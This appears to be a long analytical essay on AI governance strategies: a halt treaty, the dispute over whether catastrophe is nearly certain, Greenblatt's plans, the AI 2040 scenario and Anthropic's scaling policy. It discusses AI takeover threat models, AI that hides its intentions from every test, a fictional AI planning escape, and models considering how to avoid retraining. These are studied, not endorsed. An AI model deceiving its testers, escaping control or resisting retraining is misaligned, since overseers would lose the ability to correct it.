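They think a fast takeoff could happen, but it isn't on this list. They do want governments to act before simply running an AI could cause a catastrophe or greatly speed up AI research. After that, a limit on training wouldn't be enough, and governments would have to monitor how everyone uses AI, which is more invasive. Existing models didn't obviously pose this problem in August 2025. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers came a year later, and similar agents could presumably work on making AI more capable. A halt that began now might therefore need stricter controls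 than those in the draft.

### Four trajectories

Before they helped write the draft, Barnett and Scher had compared a halt with three other ways governments might respond to advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes all four and rates the danger of each.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
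| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Light touch" is roughly today's situation, in which private companies develop AI and governments intervene little. "Threat of sabotage" is the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. "Harmful lock-in" is a lasting bad outcome under human rule, such as a global dictatorship.

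These ratings are opinions, and those for the halt seem to assume it works, since Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately. They also call a halt an incomplete strategy, because somebody still has to find a safe way to resume AI development. They don't rate its risk of lock-in as low. A body that can watch every large data centre and keep track of AI researchers would be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues answer that the current race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

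The first trajectory has two parts, an off switch and a halt. The off switch is the means of stopping AI development, such as chip tracking, inspections and laws, and the halt is the decision to use it. A government could build the off switch without deciding to halt, and might want it for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

### One attempt

The draft treaty begins with the claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They claim that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone will die. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

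1. Companies train AI to succeed at tasks, which gives it goals of its own. Nobody can choose these goals precisely or read them off the finished system.
2. They will differ from what people want, and an AI can achieve almost any goal better with more power and with nobody able to interfere.
3. At some point an AI will be able to defeat humanity. Developers can survive a failure before that point and learn from it, but not after it.
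4. Alignment therefore has to work on the first system past that point, where nobody could have tested it.
5. People almost never solve such a hard problem on the first try.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that a probe's defects often show up only after launch, when it's far from Earth. Engineers can run many tests on the ground, but these can't fully reproduce the actual flight.

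*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's 2025 review of the book, rejects the fourth step. Collier thinks people will have more than one attempt if AI progresses continuously, even quite fast, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous one. The book's claim makes sense to her only if current AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it teaches nothing. She thinks the claim depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely defends.

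Collier also objects to separating the policy from the theory. The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She thinks this follows from a specific scenario, in which the danger is a single AI that no other system can monitor or resist, and that can improve its own code so much that it hardly needs more chips. People who expect a different scenario would choose different policies.

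That may be a fair reading of the book, but MIRI's draft assumes much less. Its 16-chip limit is based on how long a training run takes, and it works just as well against fifty dangerous projects as against one. It would work less well if AI needed very few chips.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, denies that the book's argument depends on "FOOM", meaning an AI improving itself at explosive speed. The AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until it has won. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs: "It doesn’t have to be just one AI that gets smart enough." Even gradual progress produces a first system able to take over. Similarly, if astronomers discover an asteroid too late for a second mission, people get one chance to deflect it, however much they know about spacecraft. Developers can learn a lot from the failures of weaker AI, but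 controlling weaker AI is a different problem from controlling a system able to take over.

In her answer, Clara Collier conceded that she had carelessly used the most extreme version of FOOM. She still thought the argument needed a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems, because the book claims that current plans will certainly fail. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

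She also doubted that there is one level of intelligence at which AI can take over. An AI might be better than every human expert and still fail, perhaps because it needs slow biological experiments or because people, helped by other AI systems, fight back. But even if the level depends on the world's defences, some system could be the first to exceed it.

They also disagreed about whether the fictional AI, called Sable, changes abruptly. Its developers leave it thinking for sixteen hours, and by morning it has begun planning its escape. Collier saw this as a sudden change. Another commenter saw only a stronger version of existing behaviour, since the book points out that models in 2024 had already considered how to avoid retraining. She asked why, in that case, lessons from those models wouldn't help to contain Sable.

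I think both sides are partly right. If anyone ever builds an AI able to win, there will be a first one, but we can't infer from that how likely it is to be misaligned. A pilot's first flight with passengers is also a first attempt, and it usually goes well because flight simulators are realistic. The important question is how closely earlier AI systems resemble the first one that could win.

Deception could make early failures a poor guide to later ones, even in a slow takeoff. Suppose that AI above ability level 50 can hide its intentions from every test, and that AI needs level 100 to take over. Developers would catch only schemers below level 50, but their methods would have to work up to level 100, whether the climb from 50 to 100 took a month or ten years. Someone who expects accidents to grow gradually larger will be less worried, because people could see the trend and respond.

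Kraus similarly thinks the book doesn't justify a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to win. He adds that the rest of the world would change in the meantime. Job losses, autonomous weapons and scams could alarm the public well before superintelligence, and other AI systems could watch for signs of a plot.

### Nearly certain, or just too likely?

Much of this dispute is about whether catastrophe is nearly certain. A government could support a halt without believing that it is, if it judged the risk too high to accept.

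Suppose five things have to happen for a catastrophe. Somebody builds an AI able to win, training gives it the wrong goals, methods that worked on earlier systems fail to correct them, the AI tries to take over, and nobody stops it. If each is equally likely, given the ones before it, then

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.63^5 \approx 0.10$$

Someone who is 95% sure of catastrophe has to be about 99% sure of every step, while a 10% risk requires only 63% confidence in each. A good argument that earlier lessons will often carry over therefore refutes near-certainty, but the risk may still be large.

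The claim that doom is nearly certain depends on something making lessons from weaker AI almost worthless, such as a new paradigm, a very sudden jump in capabilities or deception that no test can detect. The weaker claim, that the risk is too high to accept, doesn't depend on any of these. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others guard against much smaller risks. Kraus, who finds the case for doom unproven, agrees that even a "small" chance is arguably too high.

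The philosopher William MacAskill challenged this position in an online exchange after criticising the book. A defender of the book thought he was fairly comfortable with the race to superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he put the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and that being able to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable. He favoured pursuing many measures that each help a little, and worried that the book would make people think anything less than a global ban was pointless.

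The book's defenders said that current safety work is insufficient, not that it is useless. MacAskill asked how they could be so sure, given that AI might help with the research and other measures might buy extra time. Another commenter asked in response how anyone could be confident enough in that work to go without a moratorium.

MacAskill also remarked that someone could consistently believe that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who did. The argument from unacceptable risk also needs a premise about what milder measures would achieve. If they would cut a 10% risk to 6%, and a halt would cut it to 2%, the further reduction of four percentage points has to justify the halt's additional drawbacks. Anyone who thinks milder measures achieve almost nothing, as MIRI does, will credit the halt with nearly the whole reduction.

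### Slow takeoffs and many developers

A slow takeoff doesn't make the risk acceptable by itself. Suppose that once AI is able to win, each new generation has only a 1% chance of being misaligned and getting past all the safeguards. Over ten generations, the risk adds up to

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$$

With many developers, each generation would include more AI systems, although these systems might help catch one another's failures. Competition would also put any developer that stopped alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason to want an enforceable agreement.

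A slow takeoff does weaken the case for halting immediately, because less drastic measures would have more time to work and clear failures might persuade governments to act. However, governments could only act quickly if they had already built the off switch. The draft would give countries 120 days to register their large chip clusters, which is too long for a two-month takeoff. In a fast takeoff, governments would have to both build the off switch and decide to use it beforehand.

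A halt, like a pivotal act, is a weaker remedy for proxy failure because it leaves existing systems in place. It would give institutions more time to regain control, but they would still have to make the reforms.

### Costs and enforcement

Collier reported that mainstream AI safety organisations consider chip limits like the book's impossible to implement and think they would "tank the global economy". *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so most people don't own any, and that everyone could keep using today's AI. On this view, people would miss out on some future gains but wouldn't become poorer than they are now. That seems right for most people in the long run, but investors who have paid for data centres expecting better AI would lose money straight away. Scher and colleagues don't estimate how far those losses would spread.

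The hardest problem for enforcement is cheating by the United States or China. Under the draft, an inspection needs the approval of the whole Executive Council, so either country could apparently block one on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own spies or treat the refusal as evidence of cheating. It could then impose sanctions or attack, but striking a nuclear power's data centres might start a war, which the halt is meant to make less likely. The agreement can last between these two countries only while both prefer it to a race.

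Smaller countries would be easier to pressure, but pressure sometimes fails. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. To make leaving harder, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, though the draft itself doesn't include this.

### If the halt breaks down

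A country that abandoned the halt could resume quickly, because the draft allows existing chips to remain and factories to make more. If governments destroyed the chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided that this protection wasn't clearly worth losing today's useful AI. The draft does let the Executive Council limit production so that nobody can build up a huge stock of chips.

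Without such a limit, a failed halt could turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. Developers who resumed after ten years would have many more chips than when they stopped, and might make several years' progress in a few months. For a related reason, MacAskill leans slightly, and with little confidence, towards faster AI development now. He would prefer AI to start automating AI research while chips are scarcer, because the shortage would limit how far it could go, and society would notice the danger earlier.

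Whether a halt is worth attempting depends on how likely it is to fail and how bad failure would be. Let $r_0$ be the risk of catastrophe without a halt, $r_1$ the risk if the halt holds, and $r_2$ the risk if it breaks down. Ignoring other costs, it reduces the overall risk if the chance of a breakdown is below

$$\frac{r_0 - r_1}{r_2 - r_1}$$

Someone who puts these risks at 10%, 3% and 15% should support a halt only if its chance of breaking down is below about 58%. For someone who puts them at 95%, 50% and 99%, the limit is about 92%. A person who is nearly certain of catastrophe can therefore accept a halt that will probably fail, while a person who merely finds the risk too high needs one with at least a near-even chance of holding.

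Those figures are based on the assumption that a halt that breaks down leaves the risk higher than no attempt would. That may be false if the halt lasts several years and alignment researchers make enough progress in that time. Then $r_2$ would be lower than $r_0$, and the attempt would reduce the risk even if the halt was certain to break down eventually.

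## Plans graded by how much time can be bought

An indefinite halt would give researchers as much time as they need to solve alignment, but governments may agree only to a much shorter one, or to none. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) proposes a plan for each level of political will, since that largely determines how much time there is for safety work.

In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on alignment, then makes a quick, possibly messy handoff of the remaining safety work to AI systems it hopes it can trust. In Plan D, the company gives safety little support, and a small internal team with limited computing power tries to get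 useful research out of the AI and prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, almost nobody is trying to make AI safe, so the priority is to build political will.

Plans can be sorted this way without first choosing a takeover scenario, because someone worried about deception and someone worried about proxy failure would both rather have ten years than two months.

### What moving between plans is worth

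Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If $p_i$ is the probability that the world ends up following plan $i$, and $r_i$ is the risk under that plan, the overall risk is

$$R = \sum_i p_i r_i$$

If only Plans A and E were possible, and they were equally likely, the overall risk would be 41%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower that risk by 0.1 × (75 − 7), or 6.8 points. Moving the same ten points from Plan D to Plan A would lower it by less, because Plan D has a small team and so is already less risky than Plan E, which has none. If the risk under Plan D were 40%, for example, the reduction would be 3.3 points.

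Despite those gains from a treaty, Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. The same calculation shows how that could be right. Suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and the same 40% risk as before. Safety work that cuts this risk by a tenth, to 36%, lowers the overall risk by 1.6 percentage points. To lower it by as much, campaigners would have to shift almost five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. An engineer at an AI company can probably do more for Plan D, while a diplomat might do more for Plan A.

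### A deal that lasts until 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed version of Plan A. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

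Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, discussed the alternatives the same month in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The project uses some of Greenblatt's letters for different plans. Its Plan B combines a domestic slowdown with sabotage of Chinese AI, Plan C uses up the American lead on modest regulation, and Plan D is to keep racing. It also has a Plan S, which is to shut down AI development.

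Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the recommended plan would unfold:

1. In the late 2020s, AI companies are close to automating their own research. The US president concludes that no government can control the result while the race continues, and offers China a joint system of regulation.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, using customer records and the fact that giant data centres are hard to hide. They find an estimated 98.5% of them.
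3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment takes a year or two to develop.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI, but only up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment, among other problems.
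6. Around 2040, once everyone is satisfied that the alignment problem is solved, they build superintelligence.

Companies would have to publish what happens in the data centres they use for research, including how they train their models and what values they try to give them. Customers' conversations would stay private. The trained models would also stay private, because terrorists could download a published model and remove its safeguards.

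These rules would also spread AI among many companies and countries. If nobody is allowed to automate research at full speed, a six-month lead is still worth only six months of progress, and published methods shrink that lead. Kokotajlo thinks a lead that small wouldn't let anyone take over the world.

The period between the deal and superintelligence would feel fast. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A citizens' dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People would be rich but would depend on a state that no longer needs their work, the situation Kulveit and colleagues warn about. The project hopes that transparency and AI advisers would help voters keep their governments in check.

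Its authors give something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Why about ten years?

Kokotajlo finds it absurd to expect anyone to solve alignment in three months. Some failures may stay hidden until it's too late, so developers can't simply test, fix and move on. There may also be several new kinds of AI between today's systems and superintelligence, and developers might have to stop and redo some of the work for each. Four six-month stops alone would take two years, more than twice the longest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. Safe methods may also be slower or need more computing power.

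He isn't sure that ten years would be enough either, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only people did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish in a few years. This is why the plan allows progress up to expert-level AI before a pause. It therefore relies on having AI do the alignment research, which MIRI considers risky.

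The longer a delay has to last, the more likely the agreement behind it is to break down. Astral Codex Ten points out that the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, collapsed over the war in Ukraine, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

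The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that nobody has found would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI and inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do it. The world would also have to survive wars and engineered pandemics for longer without the help of better AI.

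Supporters of a stricter pause, such as Scher and colleagues, would rather deal with these problems than build anything more capable. Kokotajlo's main objection is that such a pause would eventually collapse, and then the race would resume at full speed. He also worries about secret projects. Under his plan, the legal projects can speed up enough to stay ahead of a hidden one, whereas under a complete halt they stand still while it catches up. (They shouldn't speed up too much, since a hidden project would probably copy a lot of their work.)

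This disagreement is mostly about how long governments would keep their promises. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if it proved more feasible and more stable. His own plan could also end up close to a shutdown, because its pause at expert-level AI would continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

### Building up dry tinder

The plan restricts the development of algorithms but lets countries keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the deal broke down, developers would have far more chips than before, so AI could improve itself much faster than if there had never been a deal.

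He estimates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of $C$, the explosion therefore speeds up by a factor of

$$5^{\log_{10} C}$$

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would run 25 times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and 625 times faster in 2040, taking about 14 hours. A country that broke the rules could also immediately use any published algorithms that regulators had banned as too dangerous.

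The plan would put each country's new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would build its centres in Mongolia, within reach of China's army, and China would build its centres in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both countries would go back to roughly the computing power they had before it, so neither should gain much by cheating.

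Davidson doubts that this threat would work. Even a few days' delay in detecting or responding to cheating could be too long, because the intelligence explosion might already be over. The rival might also decide not to respond at all, because the cheat could destroy its data centres in return. Fear of retaliation would then discourage punishment, whereas in nuclear deterrence it discourages the initial attack. The strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the physical economy, to stop both sides from quickly rebuilding.

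China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario's figures for 2040, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both countries lost their new data centres and had to rely on their older chips, China would have only a tenth as much. An American president deciding whether to punish China would have the opposite incentive, so the threat might deter China more than it deters the United States.

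How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10%, partly because a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal.

Davidson would start by doing the reverse, banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, a cheat would still need years to build more chips. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because they can allow new data centres later but would find it very hard to demolish existing ones.

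Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative that he would be very happy with, but he prefers his own version for two main reasons. First, governments can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm. Second, he suspects that new kinds of AI cause more alignment problems than larger versions of familiar ones. If a safe method needed ten times as much computing power, a world that kept building chips could have enough within a year or two, while a world that had stopped would have to accept much slower progress.

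Forethought concedes that better algorithms also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first but isn't sure which version is safer. His argument about keeping options open is the strongest reason to limit chips first, because nobody yet knows whether the mutual threat of destruction would work.

### Would governments agree?

The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise choices, while China and everyone else behave realistically. China might accept a deal because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders currently believe that time favours them, and that they would want a deal only if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised that they weren't going to catch up.

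But the leading country has less reason to want a deal that appeals to the country behind it. Davidson's other big worry is that China would catch up in algorithms and chip technology, and would be in a much better position if the deal fell apart. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want an agreement. He argues that most Americans would still gain from one, even if they don't fear misaligned AI, because it would make a world war or a dictatorship less likely.

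Smuggled chips could ruin a deal that both sides want. If China doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding some. Weak enforcement of American export controls encourages smuggling, so Kokotajlo would either enforce them properly or abolish them.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians in the scenario hold the beliefs of AI safety researchers. The reader argued that most politicians don't see AI and China as one issue, and that the AI industry's unpopularity might lead them to take over the companies instead of negotiating abroad. Nationalizing the companies would be closer to the national project that Aschenbrenner predicted, although a government that owned them could also slow them down.

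Another critic, Richard Ngo, argued that domestic concerns might influence AI policy more than competition with China does. Kokotajlo largely agrees and now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies, then inviting China to do the same and negotiating only if China raced ahead. He thinks slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which rely heavily on American progress. If he is right, the United States could start without a treaty, but how long the slowdown could last would depend on how much China can achieve without American work to copy.

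Even two willing governments might disagree about what is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan only half of a deal, because the plan describes in great detail how to make computing power visible but has no real procedure for reaching decisions. Suppose American regulators want to raise the capability ceiling and Chinese regulators refuse. If each side has a veto, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the ceiling stays where it is, possibly for years. Without vetoes, the stricter country can only accept the risk or threaten to leave the deal.

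*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, predicts that most people will never read the plan and will reduce it to a few sentences, starting with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. Politicians could easily do the same. If they adopted those parts and kept building data centres, but left out the means of destroying them, they would create the problem Davidson describes.

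Kokotajlo thinks political limits can change quickly. He points out that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of an Anthropic model because people might bypass its safeguards. His team has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In these games, the United States and China quite often agreed to shut down AI progress, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped or gone rogue.

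Neither the US–China talks nor the White House accord of September 2026 limits how fast anyone can develop AI, but governments could take smaller steps that would make a later deal easier. 80,000 Hours lists chip tracking, whistleblower protection, and a rule that companies use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20% for research. Engineers could also build and test monitoring devices now, so that the devices would be ready if a president decided to negotiate.

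### Takeoff speed as a choice

In these plans, takeoff speed depends partly on what governments and companies do, though people debating AI strategy often treat it as a fact about the technology that researchers have to predict. The same algorithms could produce a takeoff lasting months if companies automate their research as fast as possible, or ten years if an agreement stops them from doing so.

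The number of powerful actors also depends on policy. Rapid automation could turn a small lead into dominance, while banning it and publishing research would let others catch up. A successful deal could therefore lead to a slow takeoff with many competitors instead of a fast one with a single winner.

One strategy can create the conditions that another depends on. Iterative alignment depends on having time between one system and the next. Institutional reform depends on having time to pass laws and a government that is still stronger than the AI companies. An agreement could provide all of these. It would also bring the dangers of the slow package, because widespread automation and competition could gradually push people out of decisions. Governments that reached an agreement would therefore need institutional reform more urgently than before.

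A policy can also produce the opposite of what its supporters intended. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 60% with no deal, 10% with a deal that holds, and 90% with a deal that breaks down after countries have stockpiled chips. If $h$ is the chance that the deal holds, attempting one makes a fast takeoff less likely only if

$$0.1h + 0.9(1-h) < 0.6$$

so $h$ has to be above 37.5%. Limiting the supply of chips would lower the 90%, and with it the chance of success that governments need before a deal is worth attempting.

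Governments can control takeoff speed only while they control what it depends on. These plans, like MIRI's draft treaty, assume that dangerous AI needs large data centres. An agreement might delay the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects, but it couldn't slow the takeoff once that AI arrived. Policy also has less direct influence over the third variable, the type of misalignment. A deal can give researchers ten years to look for deception, but if they miss it, regulators will raise the ceiling anyway.

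## Portfolios meant for several scenarios at once

Greenblatt grades his plans by political will, so anyone using them still has to judge how much there will be. Another approach is to choose work that would help in several scenarios, on the assumption that nobody will find out in time which one is real. Anthropic published a portfolio of this kind in 2023. So did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025.

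### Sorting scenarios by difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts scenarios by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main remaining dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, the problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

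Alignment could be easy in a fast takeoff or impossible in a slow one, so a company can use a scale of alignment difficulty without predicting takeoff speed or the number of competitors. Anthropic wanted to develop ways to make AI safer and to measure how safe it is, and expected both to be useful in every scenario.

| Scenario | Use of safety methods | Use of safety measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Show that the systems are safe |
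| Intermediate | May be what prevents a catastrophe | Check that the risk is low |
| Pessimistic | Their failure is evidence that the problem can't be solved | Help convince others to stop |

Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. In an optimistic scenario there would probably be no catastrophe even without the research, and in a pessimistic one no amount of research would be enough. Anthropic's job would then be to gather evidence and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

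The worst scenarios may look like the best ones until AI is very powerful. Suppose a company gives a 30% probability to an easy scenario, 50% to an intermediate one, and 20% to one in which AI passes every test by deception. Its new model passes all the tests, which was certain in the easy and deceptive scenarios and had a one-in-five chance in the intermediate one. The probability of the easy scenario rises to 50%, but that of the deceptive scenario also rises, to 33%.

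Anthropic thought telling these two apart was nearly impossible with most methods and "merely very difficult" with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing. It said it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't.

### Karnofsky's playbook

To avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI, Karnofsky proposed a playbook of measures that each improve the odds even if the others go badly. Its four parts are alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security.

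He thought the first AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out to be fairly easy to align. If so, a little more alignment research could determine whether they are aligned. A big success would be a method that needs few extra resources and still works on AI far beyond human level. If many developers share power, most of them could adopt such a method, and aligned systems might then heavily outnumber misaligned ones. If a single project dominates, only that project has to use it.

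Standards and monitoring give companies a reason to be careful. Even a vague standard that companies can partly evade makes it more awkward to release a model that nobody can show to be safe. Such rules would have the most time to improve in a slow takeoff, but monitoring that already exists when a fast one begins could also help. The time they buy is limited, though. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky quotes, pointed out that the effective computing power used for AI grows at least fourfold a year. A developer that ignores the rules and has a sixteenth of the leaders' resources therefore needs at most

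$$\log_4 16 = 2\ \text{years}$$

to become as dangerous as the leaders are now. Shulman still thought that a few extra months could be worth having, if researchers used them to find a better solution.

Information security makes it harder to steal a trained model. Theft can wipe out a leading country's advantage, and where there are many developers, it adds another who is probably less careful. Karnofsky thought a small number of very good security specialists could make a large difference.

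Careful AI projects are companies that keep up with their rivals but worry more about safety. If one of them gained a lead of several months, it could have its AI do a huge amount of alignment research, or produce convincing demonstrations of danger. Without such a lead, it could still develop safety practices for others to copy.

Karnofsky warned that this part of the playbook was highly controversial and that many people who worry about AI assume such projects do more harm than good. He called it the trickiest of the four, with the biggest potential downside. An AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders will. Until AI is dangerous, those leaders can always argue that they have to move fast now to have influence later. He still thought helping such a company could be right, since one person staying out hardly slows AI down. He also disclosed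 that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

One reader objected that the playbook doesn't address the danger that even aligned AI might speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

### When is it better to specialise?

A simple example shows why general measures are attractive. All the figures in it are illustrative. Suppose a specialised strategy cuts the risk of takeover by ten percentage points, but only in a scenario with a 20% probability, so its expected gain is two points. A general strategy that cuts the risk by three points in every scenario has an expected gain of three. If the scenario has probability $p$, the specialised strategy is better only when

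$$10p > 3$$

so $p$ has to be above 30%.

Here $p$ is the probability that the assumptions the strategy requires are all true, which may be higher than the probability of the whole package of assumptions. If the required assumptions are all true in 35% of cases, and the strategy works equally well in all of those cases, its expected gain is 3.5 points, which is more than the general strategy's.

The best choice also depends on how many people are already working on each strategy. Suppose each new team achieves half as much as the team before it. The first team on the general strategy gains three points, the second 1.5 and the third 0.75. On the specialised strategy, at the original 20%, the expected gains are 2, 1 and 0.5. So once one team is working on the general strategy, the next should specialise. Four teams do best by splitting evenly, which gains 7.5 points, compared with about 5.6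 if all four choose the general strategy. But people may be neglecting an approach because it doesn't work.

Some strategies achieve nothing until a lot of people work on them. Suppose a treaty is useless until four teams have worked out the law, the inspections, the chip tracking and the diplomacy, but the finished treaty has an expected gain of ten points. The four teams would do better to all work on the treaty than to split as before. But a team choosing its next project on its own would never start on the treaty, because its contribution would appear to be worth nothing.

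People disagree about portfolios partly because they disagree about which pattern is more common. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he doesn't believe that the world must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster, and he looks for ways to reduce risk a little at a time. Someone who does believe this, as MIRI more or less does, should put everything into whatever could bring about those dramatically better measures.

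### Strategies that undermine each other

Two strategies together achieve less than the sum of their separate gains if one makes the other less likely to succeed. For example, racing makes a halt harder to negotiate. If a government tries to reach superintelligence first while also proposing that everyone stop, its rival may suspect that the proposal is meant to protect a lead. The race also gives companies and investors a lot to lose from a halt.

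A frontier developer that hedges across scenarios has the same problem, because it adds to the competition. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, since some dangers may appear only in those models and some safety methods work only on them. It admitted a difficult trade-off, since the research might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. By 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier, although many people had thought the company would not push the frontier forward.

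Suppose that a careful company's research cuts the risk by three points, and that a halt would cut it by 25 points but has a 20% chance of happening. If the competition added by the company lowers that chance to 10%, the expected benefit of a halt falls by 2.5 points, and the company reduces the risk by only half a point overall. If the chance falls to 5%, the company increases the overall risk.

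Leading the race could also help bring about a halt. Karnofsky argues that the leader is the most credible party to propose one, since a losing company has an obvious selfish reason to want it. This helps only if the leader is willing to propose a halt.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company might hope to avoid the conflict by promising to stop if things look bad. It could then do research at the frontier in the easier scenarios without making the worst ones more dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, seemed to contain such a promise. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and listed the safeguards each would require. If a model was going to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to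 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The promise had an escape clause that at first covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing safeguards stay in place, but security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of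 its models. The reports include models used only internally if Anthropic decides that these pose significant extra risks.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

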